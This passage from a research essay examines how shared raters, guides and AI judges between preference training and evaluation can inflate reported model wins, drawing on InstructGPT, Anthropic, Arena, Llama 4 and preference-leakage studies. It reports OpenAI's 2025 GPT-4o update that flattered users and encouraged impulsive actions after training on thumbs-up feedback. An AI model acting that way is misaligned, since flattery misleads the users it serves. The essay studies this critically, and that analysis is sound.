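During the last phase of the project, the researchers retrained their models roughly once a week for about five weeks and gave the workers the new versions to compare, often several at a time. They used the resulting 22,000 comparisons both as training data and to track the models' progress. The workers' votes could therefore shape the next version of the model, though not the finished versions they had judged.

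Long exposure to the models may also have changed how workers judged them. Elo differences between some models were smaller than in an earlier Anthropic paper. The main reason was a change in how the models generated text, but the researchers suggest that the workforce or its expectations may also have changed, because workers had mostly been talking to better models since then. People who have spent weeks with a company's assistant may judge its responses differently from first-time users.

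Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores accurately predicted how often workers would prefer one response to another, at least within the range of scores they tested. They expected this to hold for other users only if those users were "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". The paper does not test whether ordinary users meet that condition.

### Crowdworkers compare the assistant with professional writers

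Anthropic's comparison of its models with human writers is the early result most vulnerable to overlap. The researchers hired writers on Upwork, separately from the workers who rated responses, choosing people with successful past work and good reviews. They showed the writers some examples and asked them to write nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They then removed the assistant's final reply from each conversation and had their models write a replacement.

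The researchers generated 17 replies from each of two models, one trained to be both helpful and harmless and the other only to be helpful. To avoid choosing flattering samples, they used each model's median reply, as ranked by a reward model. Crowdworkers then ranked these two replies and the writer's.

The workers preferred the helpful and harmless model to the writers 56% of the time, and the helpful-only model 51% of the time. These results did not fit well with the researchers' other Elo rankings, perhaps because the writers' prompts differed from the workers' usual conversations. The researchers therefore showed the writers' level as a wide band and described the models as roughly comparable to the writers.

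Picking the median of the 17 replies is much fairer than picking the top one, because it excludes the best as well as the worst. But a user gets a single reply, which may be one of the bad ones. The ranking also came from a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' preferences, so a "typical" reply meant one with typical appeal to the people who would judge it.

The more serious problem is that only the models had been trained on the judges' preferences. The reward model behind the helpful and harmless assistant had learned from about 160,000 comparisons by the same workforce that judged the contest, while the writers had seen only a few examples. A fairer contest would have given the writers similar feedback or used judges whose preferences neither side had studied. The reward model usually scored the models' replies above the writers', but Bai and colleagues warn that this may largely reflect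 overfitting, since the models had been trained to score well on it.

The researchers also thought that many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and that few were realistic requests. One prompt asked for a general explanation of fracking, the method of extracting oil by injecting fluid into rock. The writer began by admitting that they didn't know exactly how it works, while the model gave a fuller answer, which the researchers thought might be better. On questions like this, the model may deserve to win whoever the judges are.

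In another example, however, a prompt writer asked the model for the origin of "gaol", an old spelling of "jail". The answer contained subtle mistakes that, according to the researchers, most readers would have trouble noticing without a reference book. They warn that human feedback stops penalizing errors once they become this subtle. An error that workers overlook when they train a model will also escape them when they evaluate it. The researchers had already seen a simpler case during data collection, when workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

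### How large a shared taste would need to be

None of these papers measured a pool effect, but the size of each win shows how much one would matter. The pool effect in the invented two-by-two example was 9 points, or about 0.37 in log-odds. The table shows what each published win rate would be without an increase of that size from the contractors' shared taste.

| Comparison | Published win rate | Win rate without the assumed effect |
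|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85% | 80% |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with a steering prefix | 71% | 63% |
| OpenAI's larger summarizer against Reddit authors, adjusted for length | 65% | 56% |
| OpenAI's smaller summarizer against Reddit authors | 61% | 52% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless model against professional writers | 56% | 47% |
| Anthropic's helpful-only model against professional writers | 51% | 42% |

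The true effect could be larger or smaller than this, and it probably differed between projects. Even so, overlap can't easily explain InstructGPT's win over GPT-3, because the effect would have to be more than four times the assumed size to bring the win rate down to 50%. An effect about two-thirds of the assumed size would be enough to bring Anthropic's better result against the writers down to 50%. The early evidence that preference training improves a base model is therefore much stronger than the early evidence that it produces text as good as a professional's.

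### Model reports from 2025

In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a report on the models behind its AI features, Apple does not state whether the human graders used in training and evaluation were separate groups or came from the same vendor. Apple collected a large volume of preference data to train a reward model, and human graders disagreed on about 20 to 30% of the sample it checked. For the evaluation, Apple again used "human graders", who compared its models with rivals such as GPT-4o and checked whether answers sounded native to each region.

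Any overlap matters most for Apple's comparison of its own model before and after RLHF. In human evaluations of multilingual responses, the version with RLHF won 64% of comparisons, excluding ties. If the graders who supplied the preferences also judged the result, some of that gain may come from the model having learned their tastes. Not all of the training relied on graders, though, since the reward for mathematics prompts came from checking the answer against rules.

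*Command A* (2025) describes a model that the company Cohere built for businesses. Human annotators rated pairs of responses and improved the better one if it didn't get the top rating. Cohere used these preferences to train both the model and its reward model. For tasks that use software tools, Cohere used its own annotators and took the majority vote of at least three.

Cohere later had people compare Command A with rival models in nine languages, on about 100 prompts translated from English. It does not identify those people in its account of the test. It says that, for programming tasks, it asked annotators for feedback on style, structure and explanations so that the model's style would be one "actually preferred by human raters". That is a reasonable goal for a product, but it makes the identity of the later judges important. Cohere warns that human assessments can depend on confounding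 features of the text and on the raters' backgrounds.

*SIPO* (2025), a paper on preference training for diffusion models, a type of model commonly used to generate images, recruited 12 people to judge its results. It states in one sentence that none of them took part in developing or training the models. This most naturally means that the judges were not members of the research team, but it does not make clear whether any of them had supplied preference data.

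Reporting standards could require such a statement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. At a minimum, a developer that uses human graders should disclose their qualifications and institutional affiliations. To comply fully, it should also say how many there were and how it recruited them. Under a separate item, it should give some indication of how well the graders agreed. These tests mostly concern expert knowledge, so taste matters less than it does in comparing essays. Disclosing affiliations would reveal graders who work for the developer, but not outside contractors who had earlier supplied its training preferences.

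## Voters, expert panels and AI judges that also supply training data

Company reports often don't make clear whether the people who supplied a model's training preferences also evaluated it. Operators of public leaderboards state more plainly who votes and who receives the data. On several leaderboards, developers receive the judgments of the people who rank their models. OpenAI has described something similar inside ChatGPT, and researchers have reproduced the problem using AI models as raters.

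### Arena's voters

Arena's visitors produce training data by using the site. LMSYS (2024) wrote in an early policy post that it shared voters' preferences and one million user prompts to support research and "model improvement". Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is to remove personal information from the conversation data these tests produce, then share the data with the developers to help them improve their models.

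In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how evenly Arena distributed this data. They combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. They disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

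Several practices produced the gap. Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others. OpenAI's and Google's models reached 34% of a day's comparisons, while those of the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Arena also retired open models more often. Developers that ran their models on their own servers saw every prompt visitors sent to those models, while developers whose models ran elsewhere could request only 20% of the data involving them. Testing more versions also brought in more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

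In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organizers put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8%, which left out open-weight models such as Llama. The two sides' data mostly agree, since Singh and colleagues' estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. The organizers also replied that any developer may submit as many models as the site can handle, and that they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

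### Training on Arena data

To estimate how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and Cohere's other instruction data made up the rest. The versions answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's researchers selected from visitors' questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Singh and colleagues also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

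| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, or about 1.18 in log-odds, which is three times the pool effect assumed earlier for the InstructGPT and Anthropic comparisons. The researchers see the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU does not measure conversation, so its scores could also have stayed flat if the model became a better chat assistant for everyone.

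The experiment does not show that the model learned the voters' taste. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate example responses, and the gain may have come from practice on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. In a sample of prompts that Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Such repetition is closer to test leakage than to overlap between raters.

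LMArena objected that the 112% figure doesn't describe its live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge without human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's human rankings. That correlation comes from models developers trained in many different ways, so it may not hold for a model trained on Arena conversations. Arena's voters would have to compare the three versions to show whether the result holds on the live site. Raters from outside Arena would also have to compare them to show whether the voters preferred better answers or just answers that suited their taste.

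### Choosing a model by its votes

A developer can also fit a model to Arena's voters without training on their data, by testing several variants and releasing the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much a developer gains by submitting several variants of a model and choosing the best. Two variants of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap corresponds to a 55% win rate for the better variant against the other, and nine other models ranked between them. Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1,069 and 1,052, so some of the benefit of choosing the best comes from chance. LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000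 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

New votes remove the effect of luck on a variant's score, but not any advantage it has because Arena's voters like its style. Arena now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

### The Llama 4 variant

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on Arena for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the announcement on his page *Llama 4*. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but it was not the version that people could download.

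Arena responded that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. That version ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The article cautions that the differences between models' scores are often marginal, so the drop of thirty places makes the gap look larger than it was.

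The episode shows that a developer can win many more votes by tuning a model for human preference. It does not show a pool effect, because Arena's statement does not specify whose preferences Meta used. If Meta tuned the model on Arena votes, the high rank may reflect a taste specific to Arena's voters. If it used its own raters, the rank suggests that Arena's voters shared those raters' tastes, which would be evidence against the premise that pools differ in taste.

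Arena has since tightened its rules. It now lists a model before public release only if the developer confirms in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until voters have judged the public version. A developer can still tune a model for Arena's voters, as long as it releases that model.

### Publishing the votes

In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) argues that Arena should publish all its data. He distinguishes training on the test set, which is cheating, from training on the test task. He considers training on many human preferences a legitimate way for developers to learn to satisfy them. In his view, the unfairness comes from some developers having far more of the data than others.

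Publishing all the data would make the contest fairer between developers, but it would also increase the overlap, because every developer could train on the same voters' choices. Models that had learned the voters' taste equally well would have no advantage over one another, though they would still have one over a human writer or a model whose developer had not used the data.

The French government's arena, compar:IA, collects votes that can be used both to train models and to rank them. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe its purpose as collecting preference data in French, which developers can use for RLHF and DPO. It had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The site publishes the votes and, since November 2025, has also used them for a leaderboard, which it updates weekly.

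In October 2025 the team surveyed people who had asked for access to the data. Only 25 replied, of whom 32% used it mostly to train models and 20% mostly to evaluate them. The license does not allow training on responses from proprietary models or from some open-weight ones. The site's voters also differ from Arena's. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills program. A model trained on these votes would learn partly from students' preferences, and matching those preferences would raise its score on the site's leaderboard.

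### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described using feedback from ChatGPT users to train a model update and then to help justify launching it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out the update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

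OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model update increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under responses. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

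Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one. Its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between two responses and how much people use the model. The users seemed to like the update, and most of OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", although nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the user results and later called that decision wrong.

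User approval therefore raised a response's reward in training and counted as a success in testing. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, training will produce more of it, and the A/B test will then show an improvement. The testers who noticed a problem were instead judging against the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI does not say whether any users both supplied the training feedback and took part in the test, but two separate random samples of users would have had the same weakness.

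Thumbs data was probably not the only cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including ones for memory and fresher data, may each have contributed, although each had looked beneficial alone. The case also differs from one where a model pleases paid raters but not the public, because ChatGPT's users are the people the product is for. Recruiting a different sample of them would probably not have exposed the problem, since their immediate reactions were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted the model to do for them. In the terms used earlier, a liking for flattery is closer to a shared bias than to the taste of one pool.

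OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioral concerns even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could give direct feedback. These volunteers may judge differently from ordinary users, but they could describe problems that can't be reported with a thumbs-up.

### Scale AI's experts

Scale AI, one of the vendors that supplied InstructGPT's contractors, opened the SEAL Showdown leaderboard in September 2025. The votes come from contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for freelance work on AI, according to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025). They get free access to leading models through an app that occasionally asks them to compare two responses. They can skip the comparison, and Scale does not pay them for voting, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

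The contributors are paid to help build AI models. Outlier describes them as an expert network, including mathematicians, linguists, writers and lawyers, who "train AI for OpenAI, Meta, and Microsoft". Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) also credits them with helping to build the most advanced models. The same pool therefore supplies both training raters and evaluation raters. This does not show that anyone who was paid to rate a particular model's responses later voted on that model.

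The launch ranking shows no obvious advantage for the clients Outlier names. Of the 13 entries in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat scored highest at 1,113, but OpenAI's o4-mini scored lowest at 993, just below Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000. This is weak evidence either way, because the models differed greatly in ability and Outlier does not say which of them its contributors helped to train.

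The voters were mostly young and highly educated, with a median age of 31. Like other voters, they preferred longer answers. A response 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. When Scale adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat moved into first.

Scale promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking. It also withholds data from a substantially similar source until the data are at least 60 days old. The delay stops developers from training on the latest questions, but voters' tastes probably change much more slowly, as the steady choices of Arena's voters suggest. It is unclear whether Scale counts the comparisons that Outlier contributors make for paying clients as similar data. If it does not, developers can keep training on the preferences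 of the people who rank their models.

### AI judges and their students

AI models now supply training data and judge finished models, so researchers can run the full two-by-two test cheaply. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the same AI model does both jobs. They had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small base model, the "student", on each set of answers. The students competed in pairs on ArenaHard and the 805-question AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged every contest.

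The researchers measured the bias with a preference leakage score. For each student in a pair, they took its average win rate across the two judges related to the pair. They then calculated how far its win rate with its own judge exceeded that average, as a percentage of the average, and took the mean of the two students' results:

score = ½ × [(W(A,A) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B,B) − M(B)) / M(B)]

Here W(A,A) is the win rate of model A's student when model A judges, and M(A) is that student's average win rate across judges A and B. When the two students are equally strong, the score equals the pool effect. In that case, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge picked its own student about 62% of the time.

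| Models that trained and judged the students | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every pair of judges with a large effect included Gemini, while the pair of GPT-4o and LLaMA showed almost none. A small classifier identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. Even if it was always right about the Gemini student's responses, it must have been right about the other two students' responses about 74% of the time, assuming equal numbers from each student. The pair's small effect is therefore probably due to GPT-4o and LLaMA having similar preferences, at least about the features that separated their students, rather than to their students writing alike.

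Recognition does not explain why the judges favored their students. When Li and colleagues showed judges a single response and asked whether their own student had written it, they were right between 41% and 53% of the time. Style and formatting explained part of the favoritism. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. The favoritism was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

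The bias also appeared when the judge was not the model that wrote the training data. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When the researchers trained new students on the first students' answers, the original models still favored the new students descended from them, with a score of about 20%.

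The training method strongly affected the score, which is the most relevant result for human raters. The large scores came from supervised training, in which students imitated the related model's own answers. When the researchers instead trained students on human-written answers and then used DPO, with GPT-4o or Gemini only choosing the better of two existing responses, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. The smaller figure is the better comparison for preference training, although the example answers that InstructGPT's contractors wrote may have passed on more of their style than their rankings did. The DPO result comes from one student model and one pair of judges, so the ratio could differ with other models or judges.

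Preference leakage may also affect the experiment with Arena data. GPT-4o was the judge, so if the Arena conversations included responses from OpenAI's models, some of the rise in win rate could reflect GPT-4o's bias toward text from its own model family. Mixing in unrelated data does not remove the problem, since Li and colleagues found that the bias grew steadily with the share of related data and had no safe threshold.

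The measured effect on a real leaderboard was small. AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as judge, ranked three Vicuna models, which had learned from models in GPT-4's family, an average of 1.33 places higher than Arena's human voters did. The researchers then tested ways to correct the bias on comparisons that people had already judged. GPT-4's mistakes in favor of its students outnumbered its mistakes against them by 17.8 percentage points, as a share of the relevant comparisons. Changing the judge's instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set cut the difference to 7.3 points. The measure treats the human choice as correct, so it cannot detect a bias that the judge shares with those people.

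## Shared rating instructions

Training and evaluation raters who follow the same guide can judge alike even when no one belongs to both groups. The guide can treat rambling as a fault, set the weight of accuracy relative to friendliness, or describe a good refusal. A model trained on choices made under the guide learns to meet its standards, which gives the model an advantage over a human writer who has never read it.

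### Whom OpenAI aligned InstructGPT to

Ouyang and colleagues discuss this influence under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" They list their labelers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and themselves, because they wrote the labelers' instructions and settled unclear cases in a shared chat room. They add that doing paid work for the people who wrote the instructions also influenced the labelers. OpenAI's customers had some influence too, because they wrote most of the prompts.

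The screening test added to the researchers' influence. The researchers compared candidates' flags of sensitive text and rankings of responses with their own, and they graded candidates' answers to delicate prompts. Only the last part of the test, in which candidates listed the groups whose sensitive speech they felt able to recognize, did not measure candidates against the researchers' judgment.

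In the guide for the final evaluation, a helpful response is clear, answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble. A truthful response contains no false or misleading claims, and a harmless one treats people with respect and gives no dangerous advice. When these criteria conflict, raters should usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but on low-stakes tasks they should prefer a much more helpful response to a slightly more truthful one. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

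During training, the labelers had put helpfulness first. To illustrate how much the change could matter, suppose that the log-odds of choosing a response equal its advantage in helpfulness times one weight, plus its advantage in truthfulness times another. In training, the weights are 2 for helpfulness and 1 for truthfulness, and in the evaluation they are reversed.

| Response compared with its rival | How often raters choose it in training | How often raters choose it in the evaluation |
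|---|---|---|
| More helpful by 1, equally truthful | 88% | 73% |
| More helpful by 1, less truthful by 0.5 | 82% | 50% |
| More helpful by 1, less truthful by 1 | 73% | 27% |

Both sets of instructions favor the more helpful of two equally truthful responses. When the more helpful response is less accurate, a model that has learned the training priorities can lose the comparison, so the change in instructions made the evaluation a stricter test on some prompts. InstructGPT kept some of its training priorities, and it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when a prompt asked for text that was as biased as possible.

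The evaluation guide also weakens OpenAI's check with held-out labelers, who presumably followed the same guide as the regular labelers. The two groups may have given similar rankings partly because of the guide, and we can't tell from the check how people without it would have chosen.

### Anthropic's looser instructions

Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

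Anthropic still gave the workers detailed instructions to check facts, distrust web links and never reward a false claim. The assistant should be polite and suitably humble, and avoid chatter. In a worked example about introducing a new dog to a cat, Anthropic praised a cautious, correct answer and criticized two others, one that cited an invented statistic and one in which the assistant claimed to have a son and several pets. The researchers also discussed difficult cases on Slack with about 30 regular workers.

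It is unclear how closely workers followed this guidance. The researchers may have added the warning about links only after workers had rewarded dead ones. Anthropic's reward model scored a confident but inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than a response that admitted ignorance. People wrote both responses, but the reward model was trained only on text written by models. Its mistake may therefore be weak evidence of what the workers themselves would have chosen.

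The choice of criterion had a much larger effect. In one task, workers picked the more helpful response. In another, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the worse one. A reward model trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other. The workers and prompts also differed between the tasks, so the instructions were not the only cause. Still, a helpful answer to a dangerous request is usually harmful, and raters who must choose between the two need someone to decide which matters more.

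If OpenAI gave its guide to a second group of raters, those raters would adopt many of its researchers' priorities. Anthropic's guide left more to the workers' judgment, so a second group's choices would depend more on their own tastes.

### Raters as extensions, evidence or authorities

Whether reusing instructions is a flaw depends on the raters' role. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles. Raters can act as an *extension* of the designers, judging as the designers would if they had time to read every response. They can supply *evidence* about something outside the designers' control, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they can have *authority*, meaning their decision counts because they represent the public, as a jury's does.

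Each role calls for different raters and questions. To use raters as an extension of themselves, designers should hire people who agree with them and ask which response best fits company policy. To use raters as evidence about facts, designers should hire knowledgeable people and ask what is true. To give raters authority, designers should draw a random, representative group and ask how the system ought to behave. Coyne writes about training, but the raters' role also affects what an evaluation under the same instructions would measure.

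| Role of the raters | What a win under the training instructions would show |
|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | The model behaves as its designers wanted |
| Evidence about facts | The model is more accurate, unless the instructions lead both groups into the same mistake |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community would approve, if the new raters represent it |
| Authority | A new representative group reached the same decision, if the instructions left the decision to it |

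Coyne classifies InstructGPT's raters as an extension of OpenAI's researchers. On that reading, OpenAI was right to give its evaluation raters detailed instructions, because it wanted to know whether the model had learned what the researchers meant. The evaluation results are weaker evidence that other people would like InstructGPT's responses. He classifies Anthropic's workers as evidence, and criticizes the Slack channel because the researchers' opinions on hard cases made the workers' judgment less independent.

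Coyne also finds OpenAI's instructions ambiguous. A labeler who must ensure that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. He suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why raters often disagree. All 19 labelers who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but the instructions could still be ambiguous, since two people may each find an instruction clear and understand it differently.

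Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each quality. He argues that the company can decide on tone, because no tone is objectively correct and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Medical dosages call for evidence, and whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy calls for authority. His advice on tone is reasonable for a product. But if the company also tells its evaluation raters which tone to prefer, a model's win against a human writer partly measures how well each followed a house style that only the model has learned.

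### How the question changes the answer

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the annotators or the way researchers set up the task. They took 720 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, each with two responses, and recruited 33 computer science students. In one version of the task, students rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose the better one or neither. Each student judged the same items in both versions, at different times and in a different order.

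Students agreed with one another about equally often in the two versions, making the same choice on 54% of pairs when the researchers inferred their choices from ratings and on 59% when they chose directly. But the choice inferred from a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, compared with about 36% expected by chance. The two versions also produced different sets of strongly disputed items, with an overlap score of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Replacing the students with AI models changed the disputed items even more, and the overlap fell below 0.07.

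The students' instructions were deliberately vague and did not define "quality". The experiment therefore shows that a question's format affects people's answers, but not how much a specific written criterion would change them.

Some of the mismatch would have occurred even without a change of format, because people don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A rater with an 80% chance of picking a favored response each time would be this consistent, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The tasks differ, but the students' 60% is only 8 points lower, which suggests that changing the format added only modestly to people's usual inconsistency.

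Information about the user can have a larger effect. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) studied questions that leave out what the user needs. Giving evaluators the missing context could reverse which of two models ranked higher. Evaluators also relied less on surface features, so a more specific task can reduce the influence of style as well as create a shared preference. Human evaluators called more ties when both responses used the context well.

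Small changes in wording can also affect AI judges. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers reworded a prompt for AI annotators without changing its meaning. Rearranging the clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other versions, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference. The task came from business research, not preference rating. If AI judges of chat responses are as sensitive, a developer who uses the same judge prompt in training and evaluation may carry over the effects of its phrasing as well as its criteria.

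### Preferences formed on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't record a settled preference. They draw on long-standing findings that survey respondents often answer questions they have no opinion about, and that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind.

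The researchers looked for signs of this in PRISM, the 2023 dataset behind PRISM-X, and in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. They found pairs of similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

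They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM in which a person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, as when one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, as when one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to ratings in general.

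Wording affected ratings in PluriHarms. Among 281 pairs of ratings on prompts that meant the same thing, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of pairs, but by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and an equivalent request at 0. The comparison used only three pairs of equivalent prompts, so the percentages may not hold for other prompts.

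More consistent raters scored the prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not easily screen for consistent raters in advance.

The correlation does not establish that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 will appear consistent partly because the scores have little room to differ. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They answer the objection that people were simply careless by reporting that the problem remained among raters who passed attention checks.

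Unstable preferences affect the argument about overlap in two opposite ways. First, random choices push win rates toward 50%, which makes pools look more alike. Suppose that pool A would give a model a 65% win rate and pool B 52%. If 30% of the choices in each pool were coin flips, the measured win rates would be 60.5% and 51.4%, and the gap would shrink from 13 points to about 9. Second, a model can't gain much by learning preferences that its raters don't reliably hold.

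Raters without a settled preference are easier to influence, so they may consistently reward humility or brevity if a guide tells them to. Training raters and evaluation raters could then share a preference that neither group had before reading the guide. High agreement under a detailed guide is therefore weak evidence that people outside the study share the raters' taste.

The two-by-two test can't detect this effect if every rater reads the same guide, because anything the guide adds equally to both pools' taste weights cancels out, like any other shared bias. Two pools with identical tastes would show no pool effect even if the guide accounted for most of the model's wins. Only the version of the test that varies the guide would measure the guide's contribution.

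### The Llama 2 safety evaluation

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) compared the safety of Meta's chat models with that of rival models. Human raters checked responses to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke safety violations. The researchers warned that their content standards were "likely to be biased towards" Meta's models, and that the guidelines and individual raters were subjective.

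In one example Meta published from the model's training, a user asks for a brutal "roast" full of swearing, and the response refuses on the grounds that vulgar language and hurting someone's feelings are never acceptable. Another company might allow its chatbot to write the roast. A rater applying standards like Meta's could then mark that chatbot's response as a violation, even though it did what its developer wanted.

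The researchers also used GPT-4 to judge helpfulness and safety, since it was a more capable model that was "not subject to our own guidance". This removed Meta's written standards from the judging, but GPT-4 had learned from OpenAI's raters and presumably reflected OpenAI's priorities. Its judgments are still useful, because a result that holds under both companies' standards depends less on either one.

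### What comparisons with human writers ask

Published comparisons of AI and human writing differ greatly in how much the instructions for training and evaluation overlap. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, labelers answered the same basic question, which summary was better, in both training and evaluation. The researchers wanted summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments", a phrase that Coyne cites as evidence that they were using labelers as an extension of themselves. The Reddit users whose summaries were compared with the model's had written for other readers and had no access to the researchers' judgments.

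Anthropic's comparison with professional writers was similar. Bai and colleagues describe no separate criteria for this test, so their regular crowdworkers presumably applied the ones they had learned while producing training data. The writers had only some examples to learn those criteria from.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked its raters quite different questions. The researchers showed 100 university students a question with two answers, one by an AI model and one by a real user of an online platform, without identifying the AI. Students chose the answer that looked more like a real user's and, separately, the answer they would prefer to like or endorse. The table compares those questions with the guides that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022. OpenAI's column comes from its evaluation guide, which ranked the main criteria differently from its training instructions.

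| Criterion | OpenAI's guide | Anthropic's guide | Questions to the students |
|---|---|---|---|
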